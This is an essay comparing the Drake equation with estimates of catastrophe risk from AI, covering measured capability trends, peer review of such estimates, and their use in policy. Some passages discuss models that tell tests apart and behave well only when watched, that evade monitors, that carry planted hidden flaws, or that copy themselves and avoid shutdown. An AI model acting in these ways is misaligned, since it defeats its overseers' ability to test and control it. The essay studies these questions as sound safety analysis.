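- N* is the number of stars in the survey.
- FQ is the fraction of those stars that are quiet enough, with few flares or changes in brightness, for astronomers to study their planets.
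- FHZ is the fraction of quiet stars with a rocky planet in the habitable zone.
- FO is the fraction of those planets that the telescope can observe.
- FL is the fraction of observable planets that have life.
- FS is the fraction of planets with life on which it produces a gas the telescope can detect.

The astronomers planning a survey choose the first quantity and can measure or calculate the next three. They have to guess the last two, FL and FS, but the survey then tests the guess. For example, if the first four multiply to 100 planets, setting FL at 10% and FS at 50% predicts about five detections. The chance of finding none would be 0.95^100, or 0.6%, so an empty result would be strong evidence against those values.

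The test is much weaker when FL is low. If FL is 0.1%, the same survey has a 95% chance of finding nothing, so an empty result could not distinguish life on one planet in a thousand from life on one in a trillion. The test is also weaker with fewer planets: a survey of only five would have a 77% chance of detecting nothing even if FL were 10%.

A survey tests only the product of FL and FS, since a dead planet looks the same as one whose life produces no detectable gas. Astronomers also have to be sure that a gas is present and that life produced it. Bertolami mentions the announcement of possible signs of biological activity on the planet K2-18b, but other astronomers who analysed the data disputed that the telescope had detected the relevant gas.

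Seager's equation is easier to test than Drake's partly because it has no factors for intelligence, technology or the lifetime of a civilisation. A completely successful survey could therefore establish that life is common but leave N almost as uncertain as it is now.

### What researchers can measure about AI

Equations for AI catastrophe also contain both measured and unmeasured quantities, and most of the measured ones concern what AI systems can do.

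METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025 and which has a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes. In January 2026, METR (2026) calculated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024 on its new set of tasks, compared with every 109 days on the old set. Those rates correspond to 17-fold growth per year on the new set and tenfold on the old.

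The horizons are approximate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that they would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as individual people differ. That puts Opus 4.5 anywhere from about two to eleven hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

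Multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly changed between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them 30. The tenfold step from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than the tenfold step from 30-minute to five-hour tasks.

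METR may also be running out of suitable tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* notes that by February 2026 AI agents had written a web browser and a compiler, projects that would take people weeks or months. Its author doubted that METR could produce tasks long enough to measure the best agents for the rest of the year. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were getting harder to measure.

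A second measure, the Remote Labor Index, is closer to ordinary work. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its new model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

A third is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. The developer OpenAI published its figures in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed the measure as a basis for shared safety standards. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed the results for 13 models tested on OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by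 about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast, though the second rate is based on less than a year of releases.

These figures are good evidence about Carlsmith's first premise, that it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform people at tasks that bring power, but they are incomplete even for that. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, a task that requires judgement, and that its staff found none of the results useful.

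Measures such as pretraining loss give very little information about whether people could control AI systems far more capable than people in every important respect. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers train models to solve problems and to be honest and harmless. Two models with the same loss could therefore behave very differently. Researchers can test how today's models behave, but nobody has a system that capable, so nobody can measure how often one would stay under control.

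### A low risk that depends on limited capabilities

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning goals or tendencies that their developers did not intend. The argument rests on several claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe misalignment across many situations would very likely have been noticed.

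METR's reviewers agreed in October that the risk was probably low (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They thought so mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

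Suppose the chance that a model is dangerously misaligned could be anywhere from 1% to 50%, and the chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe is 0.1%. The risk is then at most 0.05%, despite the uncertainty about alignment. If a later model has a 50% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, and alignment is just as uncertain, the risk is between 0.5% and 25%.

The number of habitable planets limits N in the same way, but that number will barely change in a human lifetime, whereas AI capabilities change within months. If time horizons keep doubling every 89 days, a judgement about the models of July 2026 will be little help in judging those of July 2027. Anthropic's list of limitations includes the possibility that capabilities and tendencies change suddenly as models get larger.

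METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a separate assessment of the risks from AI that automates AI research, agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Experiments on AI systems

People who study AI have a large advantage over people who study civilisations because they can run experiments. Chemists can try to reproduce some of the steps by which life began, which may eventually narrow the estimates of fl, but nobody can rerun the Earth's history to see how often intelligence evolves. An AI developer can train the same model twice with one change and compare the results. Developers can also train models in ways designed to produce bad behaviour, and Anthropic cites its experience with such training as one reason to think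 that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely.

This makes it possible to replace an untestable question about AI with a narrower one that can be tested, as Seager did for the search for life. For example, developers could plant a hidden flaw in each of 20 models and count how many of the flaws independent auditors find. Even a perfect score would leave some doubt, because auditors who miss 14% of such flaws would still have about a 5% chance of finding all 20.

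In such experiments, unlike in astronomy, the subject may notice that it is being studied. In November 2026 Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor compared 19 tests of alignment with 36 tests of capability. According to METR's *Notes*, they found that recent models are increasingly able to distinguish the two kinds of test, often because the setting looks fake or the task looks like a trap. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would make its developers overconfident, and running more tests of the same kind would not correct the error.

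The other difficulty is extrapolation. Researchers can safely experiment only on systems they can contain, while the later steps in Carlsmith's argument concern systems that people might not be able to contain. Developers could test their extrapolations by predicting, before training each larger model, how often it will evade its monitors, and then comparing the prediction with the result. A series of accurate predictions would justify more confidence in the next one. It would do much less to justify confidence in a prediction about the first model that can defeat the monitors altogether, because the developers might then have no reliable result to compare with their prediction.

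## What journals accept and what reviewers can check

Journal referees cannot compare an estimate of N with the actual number of civilisations, or check the probability that people will lose control of AI systems nobody has built. Journals have published estimates of N anyway, starting with Sagan's in 1963, but most estimates of the probability of catastrophe from AI have come out as reports, essays and preprints, which are papers that researchers post online without waiting for a journal.

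### The Drake equation in journals

Several of the papers appeared in the *International Journal of Astrobiology*. In 2009 it published Duncan Forgan's *A Numerical Testbed for Hypotheses of Extraterrestrial Life and Intelligence* (2008), which replaced the equation's averages with a Monte Carlo simulation of the galaxy. Forgan wrote that researchers had no agreed way to assign values to the biological factors and no means of estimating their errors. His simulation could show how widely the results vary, but it still required someone to make assumptions about those factors first.

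In 2012 the same journal published *A Stochastic Process Approach of the Drake Equation Parameters* (Glade, Ballet and Bastien, 2011), which added time to the equation. The paper treats civilisations as appearing at random and lasting for random periods. If they appear at an average rate λ and last for L years on average, the number in existence eventually follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of λL, which is the Drake equation's N. The standard deviation of a Poisson distribution is the square root of its mean, so the model also gives an error for N.

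Glade and colleagues got 700 civilisations, with an error of about 4%, by setting λ at 0.07 a year and L at 10,000 years. They got ten with an older set of guesses, which put λ at 0.001. The 4% measures random variation when the factors are known exactly. Changing the guesses changed the answer by a factor of 70. *A Stationary Drake Equation Distribution as a Balance of Birth-Death Processes*, which extends their model, appeared in a series of short notes that editors screen but do not send to referees.

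Other papers have focused on the spread of possible answers. According to *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020), Maccone's log-normal version of 2010 gave thousands of civilisations, with a standard deviation larger than the mean. The 2020 paper linked a version of the equation for biological civilisations with one for artificial intelligences. Mieli, Valli and Maccone (2023), in *Astrobiology, Resolution of the statistical Drake equation*, worked through the log-normal method in 50 steps. Frederick Bloetscher's *Using predictive Bayesian Monte Carlo-Markov Chain methods* (2019), in *Acta Astronautica*, called earlier models "widely speculative" and suggested that data from the Kepler telescope might now support a useful one. However, Kepler's data bear on how common planets are, while the speculation was mostly about life and civilisations.

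*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, probably the best known of the probabilistic versions, seems never to have appeared in a journal. Quartz's *We may have answered the Fermi Paradox* reported in 2018 that Sandberg and colleagues had submitted the paper to the *Proceedings of the Royal Society*. In June 2026, the University of Oxford's repository still listed it as "Not published" and "Not peer reviewed", under the heading "Journal article".

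### Where estimates about AI appear

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's four-layer estimate of the chance of catastrophe from AI is unusual because, according to Grossi's citation, it was published in a journal, *Philosophy of AI*. Carlsmith's estimate first appeared as a report for the foundation where he worked, Bates's as an essay contest entry, and the 2.6% estimate from Bentham's Bulldog as a blog post.

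Some of this work has still had reviewers. Carlsmith's report received ten public reviews that included the reviewers' own numbers, and METR published its disagreements with Anthropic's risk report. Readers can see those objections, whereas a journal's referees usually write in private. Unlike a public reviewer, however, a referee can recommend that the journal reject a paper until its author fixes a mistake.

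Machine-learning conferences have begun to accept arguments without new data. The International Conference on Machine Learning opened a track for position papers in 2024, and NeurIPS, another large conference, did so in 2025. Reviewers on these tracks are supposed to judge how well a paper supports its position, whether or not they agree with it. An estimate of P(doom) could qualify if its author argued for more than the number.

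In October 2025 arXiv, the main preprint server for physics and computer science, announced that its computer science section would take review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. It said AI had made such papers quick to write and its volunteer moderators could not keep up. If the moderators classed a report like Carlsmith's as a position paper, it would now have to pass peer review before arXiv posted it. The change did not cover the physics sections, where Bertolami posted his paper on the Drake equation a few weeks later.

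### What a referee can check

A referee who cannot check a value can still check how the author got it and what the author did with it:

- Does the formula follow from its definitions, do the units match, and do the listed inputs give the printed result?
- Where does each value come from, and does that source support it?
- How far does the result move when each input moves across its plausible range?
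- Can someone else rerun the calculation, using the author's code if there is any?
- Does the conclusion state the assumptions it depends on, in the abstract as well as in the text?

Reviewers can find serious mistakes in such estimates without knowing anything about aliens. At a symposium in 2023, the planetary scientist Pascal Lee concluded that N is about 1. Centauri Dreams' *Galactic Civilizations* (2023) reports that he set fi, the fraction of living planets on which intelligence evolves, at 0.0002 by dividing the roughly one million years since *Homo erectus* appeared by the age of the Earth. But this gives a fraction of the Earth's history, not a fraction of planets. If every planet with life produced intelligence exactly when the Earth did, fi would be 1, and Lee's method would still give 0.0002.

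Bertolami's preprint has a problem with units. In the Drake equation, a rate per year multiplies a lifetime in years, so the years cancel. Bertolami replaces the rate with 0.075, the fraction of the galaxy's stars that resemble the Sun, which leaves nothing in his formula to fix the unit of time. He arrives at:

N = 1.4 × 10^-8 × Δt

Here Δt is the time spent searching. He concludes that N reaches 1 after at least 22 years if the search covers about ten frequencies. Setting N to 1 gives a Δt of 71 million. If the unit is seconds, that is 2.3 years, or about 22 years for ten frequencies, which is presumably how he got his figure. If the unit is years, as it is for L in the original equation, the same search would take 710 million years.

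His formula also divides by the fraction of stars that have planets, so it gives more civilisations when planets are rarer. He sets that fraction at 0.001, although astronomers have found it is close to 1. Using the measured value would cut his N by a factor of about a thousand.

Code matters more for a simulation than for a formula, because nobody can repeat thousands of random draws by hand. Lumina's model is open to inspection, so readers can see that a choice of logarithm is the likely reason Lumina could not reproduce the 52%.

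### The Nottingham estimate

Tom Westby and Christopher Conselice, of the University of Nottingham, published *The Astrobiological Copernican Weak and Strong Limits for Extraterrestrial Intelligent Life* (2020) in *The Astrophysical Journal*. They estimated that the galaxy has at least 36 civilisations capable of communicating, with a range from 4 to 211.

They reasoned from the Earth, which took about five billion years to produce such a civilisation. Their "strong" condition is that any suitable planet will do the same when it is between 4.5 and 5.5 billion years old. Their "weak" condition allows it to happen at any time after five billion years. They used astronomical data to estimate how many stars are old enough, contain enough heavy elements and have a suitable planet in the habitable zone. They assumed that a civilisation communicates for 100 years, about as long as ours has so far.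 The figure of 36 comes from the strong condition.

The calculation passes the first check, since the listed inputs multiply to about 36. The astronomical values have good sources, but the other values come from Earth alone, and the fractions for life, intelligence and technology are all set to 1.

In *Life on Earth Is a Sketchy Guide to an Alien Civilization* (Nautilus, 2020), the astrophysicist Caleb Scharf argued that this reasoning suffers from "winner bias". If intelligence had appeared on Earth much earlier or much later, the people doing the calculation would have taken that date as typical. He also doubted that life tends towards intelligence, since bacteria and some other organisms have hardly changed for hundreds of millions of years or more.

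The range from 4 to 211 reflects only the uncertainty in the astronomical inputs. A referee could have asked for a table that varied the other inputs too. If civilisations communicate for 10,000 years on average, the estimate rises from 36 to 3,600. If only one suitable planet in a million ever produces a civilisation, it falls to 0.000036. Both figures are outside the published range, and no observation rules out either assumption.

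Westby and Conselice call their result of 36 a lower limit and also use the phrase "upper limit", but it is neither, because it could be wrong in either direction. The assumed lifetime of 100 years may well be too short, which would make 36 too low. The three fractions are set to 1, their maximum, so 36 is too high if any of them is smaller.

The researchers were open about their assumptions, as Scharf acknowledged. Their paper's title names the two conditions, and the abstract says that the calculation depends on them. A journal can reasonably print the sentence "if every suitable planet produces a civilisation on the Earth's schedule, and each communicates for a century, there are about 36", but many people read a shorter one. Scharf complained of headlines announcing "at least 36 alien civilizations", and Astronomy's *How many extraterrestrial civilizations could be trying to communicate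 with us* reported that there are "probably about 36", although it added a caveat.

### Continents, oceans and plate tectonics

Stern and Gerya (2024) tried to replace one of the unknown fractions with something geologists can study in *The importance of continents, oceans and plate tectonics*, published in *Scientific Reports*. The Earth's outer shell consists of plates that move, collide and sink, while the other rocky planets in the solar system have a single unbroken lid. Stern and Gerya argue that the Earth also had a single lid from about 1.6 to 1 billion years ago, and that modern plate tectonics developed over the next few hundred million years. Animals appeared during the same period.

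Stern and Gerya think the first change helped to cause the second. Colliding plates raise mountains, and rivers carry phosphorus and other nutrients from the eroding rock to the sea. These nutrients feed more algae, and when algae are buried, more oxygen stays in the air. Moving plates also keep creating and destroying habitats, which pushes species to adapt. They add that a technological species needs dry land, because it could hardly learn to use fire or electricity under water.

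They therefore replaced fi with the product of two new factors:

fi = foc × fpt

The term foc is the fraction of habitable planets with both continents and oceans, and fpt is the fraction of those planets on which plate tectonics has lasted at least 500 million years. The paper puts foc between 0.0002 and 0.01 and fpt below 0.17, which makes their product, fi, at most 0.002.

This is a useful step, because astronomers may one day detect continents and oceans on other planets, and they can already study the composition of stars. But the equation treats the two conditions as enough to produce intelligence. Stern and Gerya themselves say that life on land leads to abstract thought "potentially (but not necessarily)". The equation needs a third factor for the chance that intelligence evolves on a planet with the right geology, and leaving it out sets that chance to 1. Stern and Gerya also keep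 fl at 1. With both at 1, their values of N are upper limits, and they mostly mark them with a "less than" sign.

Their printed results do not follow from the inputs they list.

| Quantity | As printed | From the listed inputs |
|---|---|---|
| N with the "1961" values | 200 to 50 million | 20 to 50 million |
| N with the two new factors | 0.006 to 100,000 | 0.0006 to 100,000 |
| The same, with L between 400 and 7.8 million years | 0.0004 to 20,000 | 0.00024 to 7,800 |
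| Planets in the galaxy with continents, oceans and plate tectonics | 500 to about 1 million | 3,000 to 2.5 million |

The errors are small compared with the width of the ranges and do not change the argument, but they show that nobody involved in publishing the paper multiplied the numbers again, which would have taken a few minutes. Checking the "1961" values would also have raised a question. Without L, Stern and Gerya's values multiply to at least 0.02, while those that Glade and colleagues attribute to the same year multiply to 0.001, so at least one of these papers is wrong about what Drake's group guessed.

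The value of foc depends on the easily missed assumption that every amount of water a planet might have is equally likely. Stern and Gerya calculate that a planet like the Earth can have both land and deep oceans only if surface water makes up between 0.007% and 0.027% of its mass. They then divide the width of such ranges by the width of the range that planets might have, whose upper limit is somewhere between 3.8% and 55%. This makes a planet as likely to have between 50% and 51% water as between 0% and 1%.

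Suppose instead that the water delivered to a planet as it forms is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude from 0.008% upward, where 0.008% is the lowest figure the paper gives. For an Earth-sized planet, foc is then between 14% and 20%, about 40 to 380 times what the paper's own method gives. By comparison, using the higher limit of three Earth oceans that the paper discusses, at which some land might still remain, would only triple foc.

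They did check foc against independent computer simulations of planets forming around red dwarfs. Between 0.06% and 0.22% of the simulated planets ended up with a suitable amount of water, which is inside their range. This is better evidence than either way of spreading the probability, although it depends on the simulation and covers only one type of star. Other researchers have got higher values. *Exo-Geoscience Perspectives Beyond Habitability*, a review from January 2026, cites an estimate of a few per cent for a favourable balance of land and water, and says it is difficult to know how likely plate tectonics is.

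The link between plate tectonics and complex life is also uncertain. Stern and Gerya acknowledge that many geologists think plate tectonics began more than 2.5 billion years ago. If they are right, it began well over a billion years before animals did, so its start cannot explain when animals appeared.

The paper states its conclusion less carefully in the abstract ("We resolve the Fermi Paradox") than in the text, which says that the paradox may be resolved if the product of the two factors is very small. The paper doesn't fully support even this weaker claim, because its range goes up to 100,000 civilisations in the galaxy, and with that many, people would still ask where they all are.

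### Authority and scrutiny

Journal publication can make a guess look like a finding, as in the headlines about 36 civilisations. Scientists also leave out the conditions on an estimate when they cite one another. *Rocky Planets as Heat Engines*, a review from August 2026, cites Stern and Gerya among others when it calls the coexistence of land and oceans "an extremely limiting condition". Bertolami cites them for the importance of geology, then assumes that the conditional probabilities linking planets, life and intelligence lie between 0.1 and 1. A reader who sees the citation would think that the two papers agree, but Stern and Gerya put the chance that a planet with life produces intelligence at 0.002 or less.

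People would go on publishing such estimates even if journals refused them. Lee presented his in a talk, and Bertolami posted his online. A referee might have noticed that Lee had divided the wrong quantities or that Bertolami's units did not match, and could have insisted on a correction. Referees could also have asked Westby and Conselice to vary the three fractions they had set to 1, which would have made the figure of 36 much harder to turn into a headline.

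The mistakes described here do not show that refereed estimates are more reliable. Stern and Gerya's arithmetic mistake passed journal review, and the misprinted formula in Sandberg and colleagues' paper lasted eight years without such a review. Public discussion does not fully replace refereeing, either. Bates's readers persuaded him to calculate several other averages, but he kept 1.6% as his best estimate, whereas a referee could have made the ordinary mean a condition of publication.

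Journals have the strongest practical case for publishing such estimates if they review the conditional claim and require authors to state the conditions with the result. An editor could require the abstract to name every unmeasured input and give the result at both ends of that input's range. Westby and Conselice's abstract would then have said that the number of civilisations might be 36, several thousand or practically zero, depending on inputs nobody knows. That abstract would have been less exciting, and newspapers would probably have ignored it.

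## Whether such estimates should guide policy

Publishing a doubtful estimate of N in a journal does little harm, because nobody has to act on it, but a government that restricts AI because of a doubtful estimate burdens people who may reasonably think the estimate is wrong. For this reason the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, hold such numbers to a higher standard in policy than in research. They do not object to forecasting AI extinction "as an academic activity", and they think companies may find the forecasts useful. They object when officials use the forecasts to limit what people may do, because a government owes an explanation to those it burdens. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly.

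On this view, Carlsmith's report can be legitimate research even if nobody should base a law on his 5% estimate. Crichton, who blamed bad policy on scientists' tolerance of bad science, treated whether an estimate is legitimate research and whether it should guide policy as the same question.

### Three ways to justify a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by appealing to past cases, theory or personal judgement.

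Insurers estimate a driver's risk of an accident from past accidents among similar drivers. A different choice of comparison group might change the estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. For extinction from AI, people have proposed comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

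Theory lets astronomers estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, including ones of a size that nobody has seen hit. They have observed thousands of small impacts and understand how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises. The nearest equivalent for AI is the assumption that a human-level system needs about as much computation as a human brain. That assumption is much less certain, and it has no bearing on whether people could control the system.

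That leaves estimates based on judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point to a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute gave participants months to persuade one another. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 still ranged from 0.25% to 12%, with a median of 3%. The median for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, was 0.38%.

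### Whether a good record is enough

People sometimes trust a forecaster who cannot explain a forecast but has usually been right. Narayanan and Kapoor argue against extending this trust to forecasts of AI extinction, partly because skill at predicting other events may not carry over. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, few people would believe it.

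Scoring also hardly penalises people who exaggerate rare risks. Imagine that one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If they forecast different sets of events, with all probabilities equally common, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be reasonably sure of seeing that the first is better.

This second argument is weak because its figure depends on how the test is set up. If both forecasters answer the same questions, about 100,000 questions are enough. Around 1,000 of those events would have a true probability below 1%. The second forecaster would expect ten of them to happen, and only about five would. A tournament could also ask only about unlikely events. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events that really have a one-in-a-million chance. If the 1% were right,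 there would be only a 5% chance that none of them happened, so that result would be good evidence that the 1% was exaggerated. But the evidence would be about those kinds of events, and the first objection would still apply to AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers. They set aside possible reasons for underestimation because they think people who want to restrict others' freedom should carry the burden of proof. A reader of the essay objected that uncertainty could also mean the estimates are too low. Narayanan and Kapoor also state that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is itself a forecast about something unprecedented. They promised to defend that claim in a later essay, but the reader's objection to this one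 is fair.

### The case for writing the model down

A policy decision still depends on a probability when officials refuse to state one. A government that does not restrict AI acts as if it thinks the risk is small or that restrictions would not work. If officials never write down which they believe, nobody can challenge that belief.

Staff at Lumina, the company that rebuilt the Drake calculation, and their collaborators have used this kind of reasoning to argue for explicit models. In 2023 they built an interactive model from Carlsmith's six premises. Users set a slider for each premise and compare their answers with those of Carlsmith's reviewers. They can also give weight to general reasons for doubt, such as the poor record of past predictions of catastrophe. Two users who get 1% and 20% can find the premise that accounts for most of the difference.

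The model's builders admit that experts' estimates differ by unusually large amounts. One expert may put a premise at 15% and another at 80%, a gap seldom seen between two meteorologists forecasting rain. A few reviewers gave no usable set of numbers because they did not accept Carlsmith's way of dividing the question, and adjusting the model's sliders cannot address that disagreement.

### California's oil platforms

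Lumina's staff cite a long argument over 27 oil platforms off southern California as evidence that explicit models can settle disputes. They say a model led 20 of 22 organisations to agree on a plan, which then passed into law almost unanimously.

*A Multi-Attribute Decision Analysis for Decommissioning Offshore Oil and Gas Platforms* (Henrion, Bernstein and Swamy, 2015) describes a model for comparing ways to decommission the platforms. The leases required companies to remove them completely. The main alternative was to cut each one off 85 feet below the surface and leave the rest as an artificial reef. The model scored both options on cost, fish production, air pollution and other effects, and users chose how much each effect mattered.

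For the largest platform, uncertainty about costs hardly affected the choice. The only weight that could reverse the result by itself was how much a user cared about holding the companies to their leases. The model was useful because it showed that the remaining dispute was mostly about values, so better cost estimates would not have resolved it.

Other sources only partly confirm the claim about agreement. Henrion, who works at Lumina, and colleagues report a "near consensus" and name local environmental groups as the only active dissenters. UCLA (2010) also counted commercial fishermen among the critics, who worried about safety and access. The state Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 2503* (2010) lists seven organisations in favour and two against, one of them the statewide branch of the Sierra Club. Those nine organisations are too few to confirm a count of 22. The claim about the vote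 is accurate. LegiScan's *CA AB2503* (2010) gives the final votes as 31 to 1 in the Senate and 68 to 2 in the Assembly.

The law has achieved little since. Smith and Byrd (2025) report in *Idle Iron Decommissioning Offshore California and the Need to Amend Reefing Legislation* that the platforms' operators have shown no serious interest in using it. The operators object to its liability rules, to the share of the savings they must give up, and to the requirement that the first applicant pay to set up the reef programme. Smith and Byrd are industry consultants who want the law changed, but the lack of reefs supports their account.

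The comparison with AI is also limited. Engineers could estimate the cost of removing a platform, and biologists could estimate how many fish lived around it, whereas the inputs to the AI model are only opinions. Writing those opinions down makes them easier to compare but no more accurate.

### Twenty-two people who disagreed

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether discussion could narrow disagreement about the risk from AI. In spring 2023 it recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about the risk (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). The participants spent eight weeks reading background material, arguing online and on video calls, and looking for evidence that might change their minds.

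| Group medians | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Extinction or other severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

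The concerned group's estimate began at 250 times the sceptics' and ended at about 170 times, and many participants said they had changed their estimates for reasons unrelated to the arguments. Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the remaining gap, because each group could summarise the other's case well. The study was not a survey of opinion, because the organisers chose people who disagreed. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, while the concerned were all domain experts referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by the wider effective altruism community.

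Participants looked for "cruxes", questions with answers due by about 2030 that would change their estimates. A question about AI has no value as information for someone whose estimate would stay the same whatever the answer. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the example of someone who puts the risk at 3% and would keep it there whether or not a cyberattack killed a hundred people.

Resolving one of the best cruxes that Rosenberg and colleagues found would be expected to close only 1.2 percentage points of a 22.7-point gap between a typical pair. The strongest cruxes included whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics, who had not found theoretical arguments persuasive, said that a demonstration would move them, while the concerned would worry less if years passed without one. Most of the other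 strong cruxes mattered to only one group. For the concerned, these were about how alignment research would go, and for the sceptics, whether AI would seek power or help to produce lethal technology.

Evidence available by 2030 is unlikely to settle all of the disagreement, because the sceptics and the concerned both roughly expect an uneventful few years. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often been followed by the extinction of others.

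### Later forecasts

The journal *Risk Analysis* published a version of the study as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), so the research met the journal's standards for publication, whether or not it is useful to governments.

By 2025, 38 questions from the larger 2022 tournament had known answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, participants had underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters most of all. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance, and domain experts 8.6%.

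Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk. The results therefore give little reason to think the experts are more likely to be right about extinction. They support Narayanan and Kapoor's doubt that a good record on ordinary questions shows whom to trust about extinction, although 38 questions is a small sample.

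They are much happier with forecasts of measurable milestones, and Narayanan has since helped to produce some as a co-author of *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The study collects monthly forecasts from 339 experts. The median expert expects AI to assist in 18% of US work hours by 2030, a forecast that anyone will be able to check in a few years.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which experts on the same panel estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause more than a tenth of humanity to die within a five-year period. Their median was 2% if AI progressed slowly until 2030 and 10% if it progressed rapidly. Both figures are judgements, but a government can do more with them than with one overall number, because it can observe how fast AI is progressing.

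### Nuclear winter

Crichton's example of a bad estimate guiding policy was nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and cool the Earth. In 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published a calculation of the effect in *Science*. Crichton paraphrased it as a product of the number of warheads, their size, the flammability of the targets, how long particles stay in the air and several other factors. He called the resemblance to the Drake equation "striking" and said none of the variables could be determined. Four years before the paper appeared, the US Office of Technology Assessment had concluded that nobody could estimate the size of such effects.

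By his account, the 1983 paper predicted that a 5,000-megaton nuclear war would cool the world by more than 35°C for three months. That figure applied to the interiors of continents. The model was one-dimensional and left out the heat stored in the oceans, which would keep much of the world warmer.

Nobody can measure how many warheads a future war will involve, but a modeller can calculate what would follow from a stated number. Other unknowns in this calculation, such as how much smoke a burning city produces and how long it stays aloft, are physical questions that researchers can study using real fires and volcanic eruptions. Narayanan and Kapoor accept a similar calculation in their asteroid example, which uses data from nuclear tests to work out how much dust would darken the sky and ruin agriculture.

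Three-dimensional models that included the oceans soon gave less than half the original cooling, and one of the modellers, Stephen Schneider, began to speak of "nuclear autumn". In 1991 Sagan warned that burning oil wells in Kuwait might cause a year without a summer, but this did not happen. Crichton counted both episodes against the theory. They are evidence against the early figures and Sagan's confidence, but also against the charge that the inputs were unknowable, because better calculations corrected the model and events refuted a prediction.

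The theory later revived. In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues used a modern climate model to simulate 150 million tonnes of smoke reaching the upper atmosphere. They found that the globe would cool by an average of 7 to 8°C, for years instead of months. The main argument is now about how much smoke would get that high. In a 2018 simulation, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory found that a war between India and Pakistan would send up far less than Robock's group had assumed. In 2025 the US National Academies reviewed the subject and still found large uncertainties in the chain of effects from weapons to food supplies.

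After four decades, researchers still have no trusted number, but they know which quantities they need to determine. Governments need the number for some decisions and not others. A war that destroys hundreds of cities is worth avoiding whatever happens to the climate, but a country far from the fighting needs to know whether it would lose one harvest or several to decide how much food to store.

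### Choosing without an agreed probability

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. A reader asked whether such policies shouldn't also work well if the risk is high. An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose a catastrophe is a loss of 1,000 units. Compulsory testing of AI systems causes a loss of 0.1 units and prevents a tenth of catastrophes, while halting development causes a loss of 50 units and prevents four-fifths. The table gives the expected loss, including the loss from the policy itself, at the final estimates of the two groups in the 2023 study.

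| Policy | If the risk is 0.12% | If the risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|
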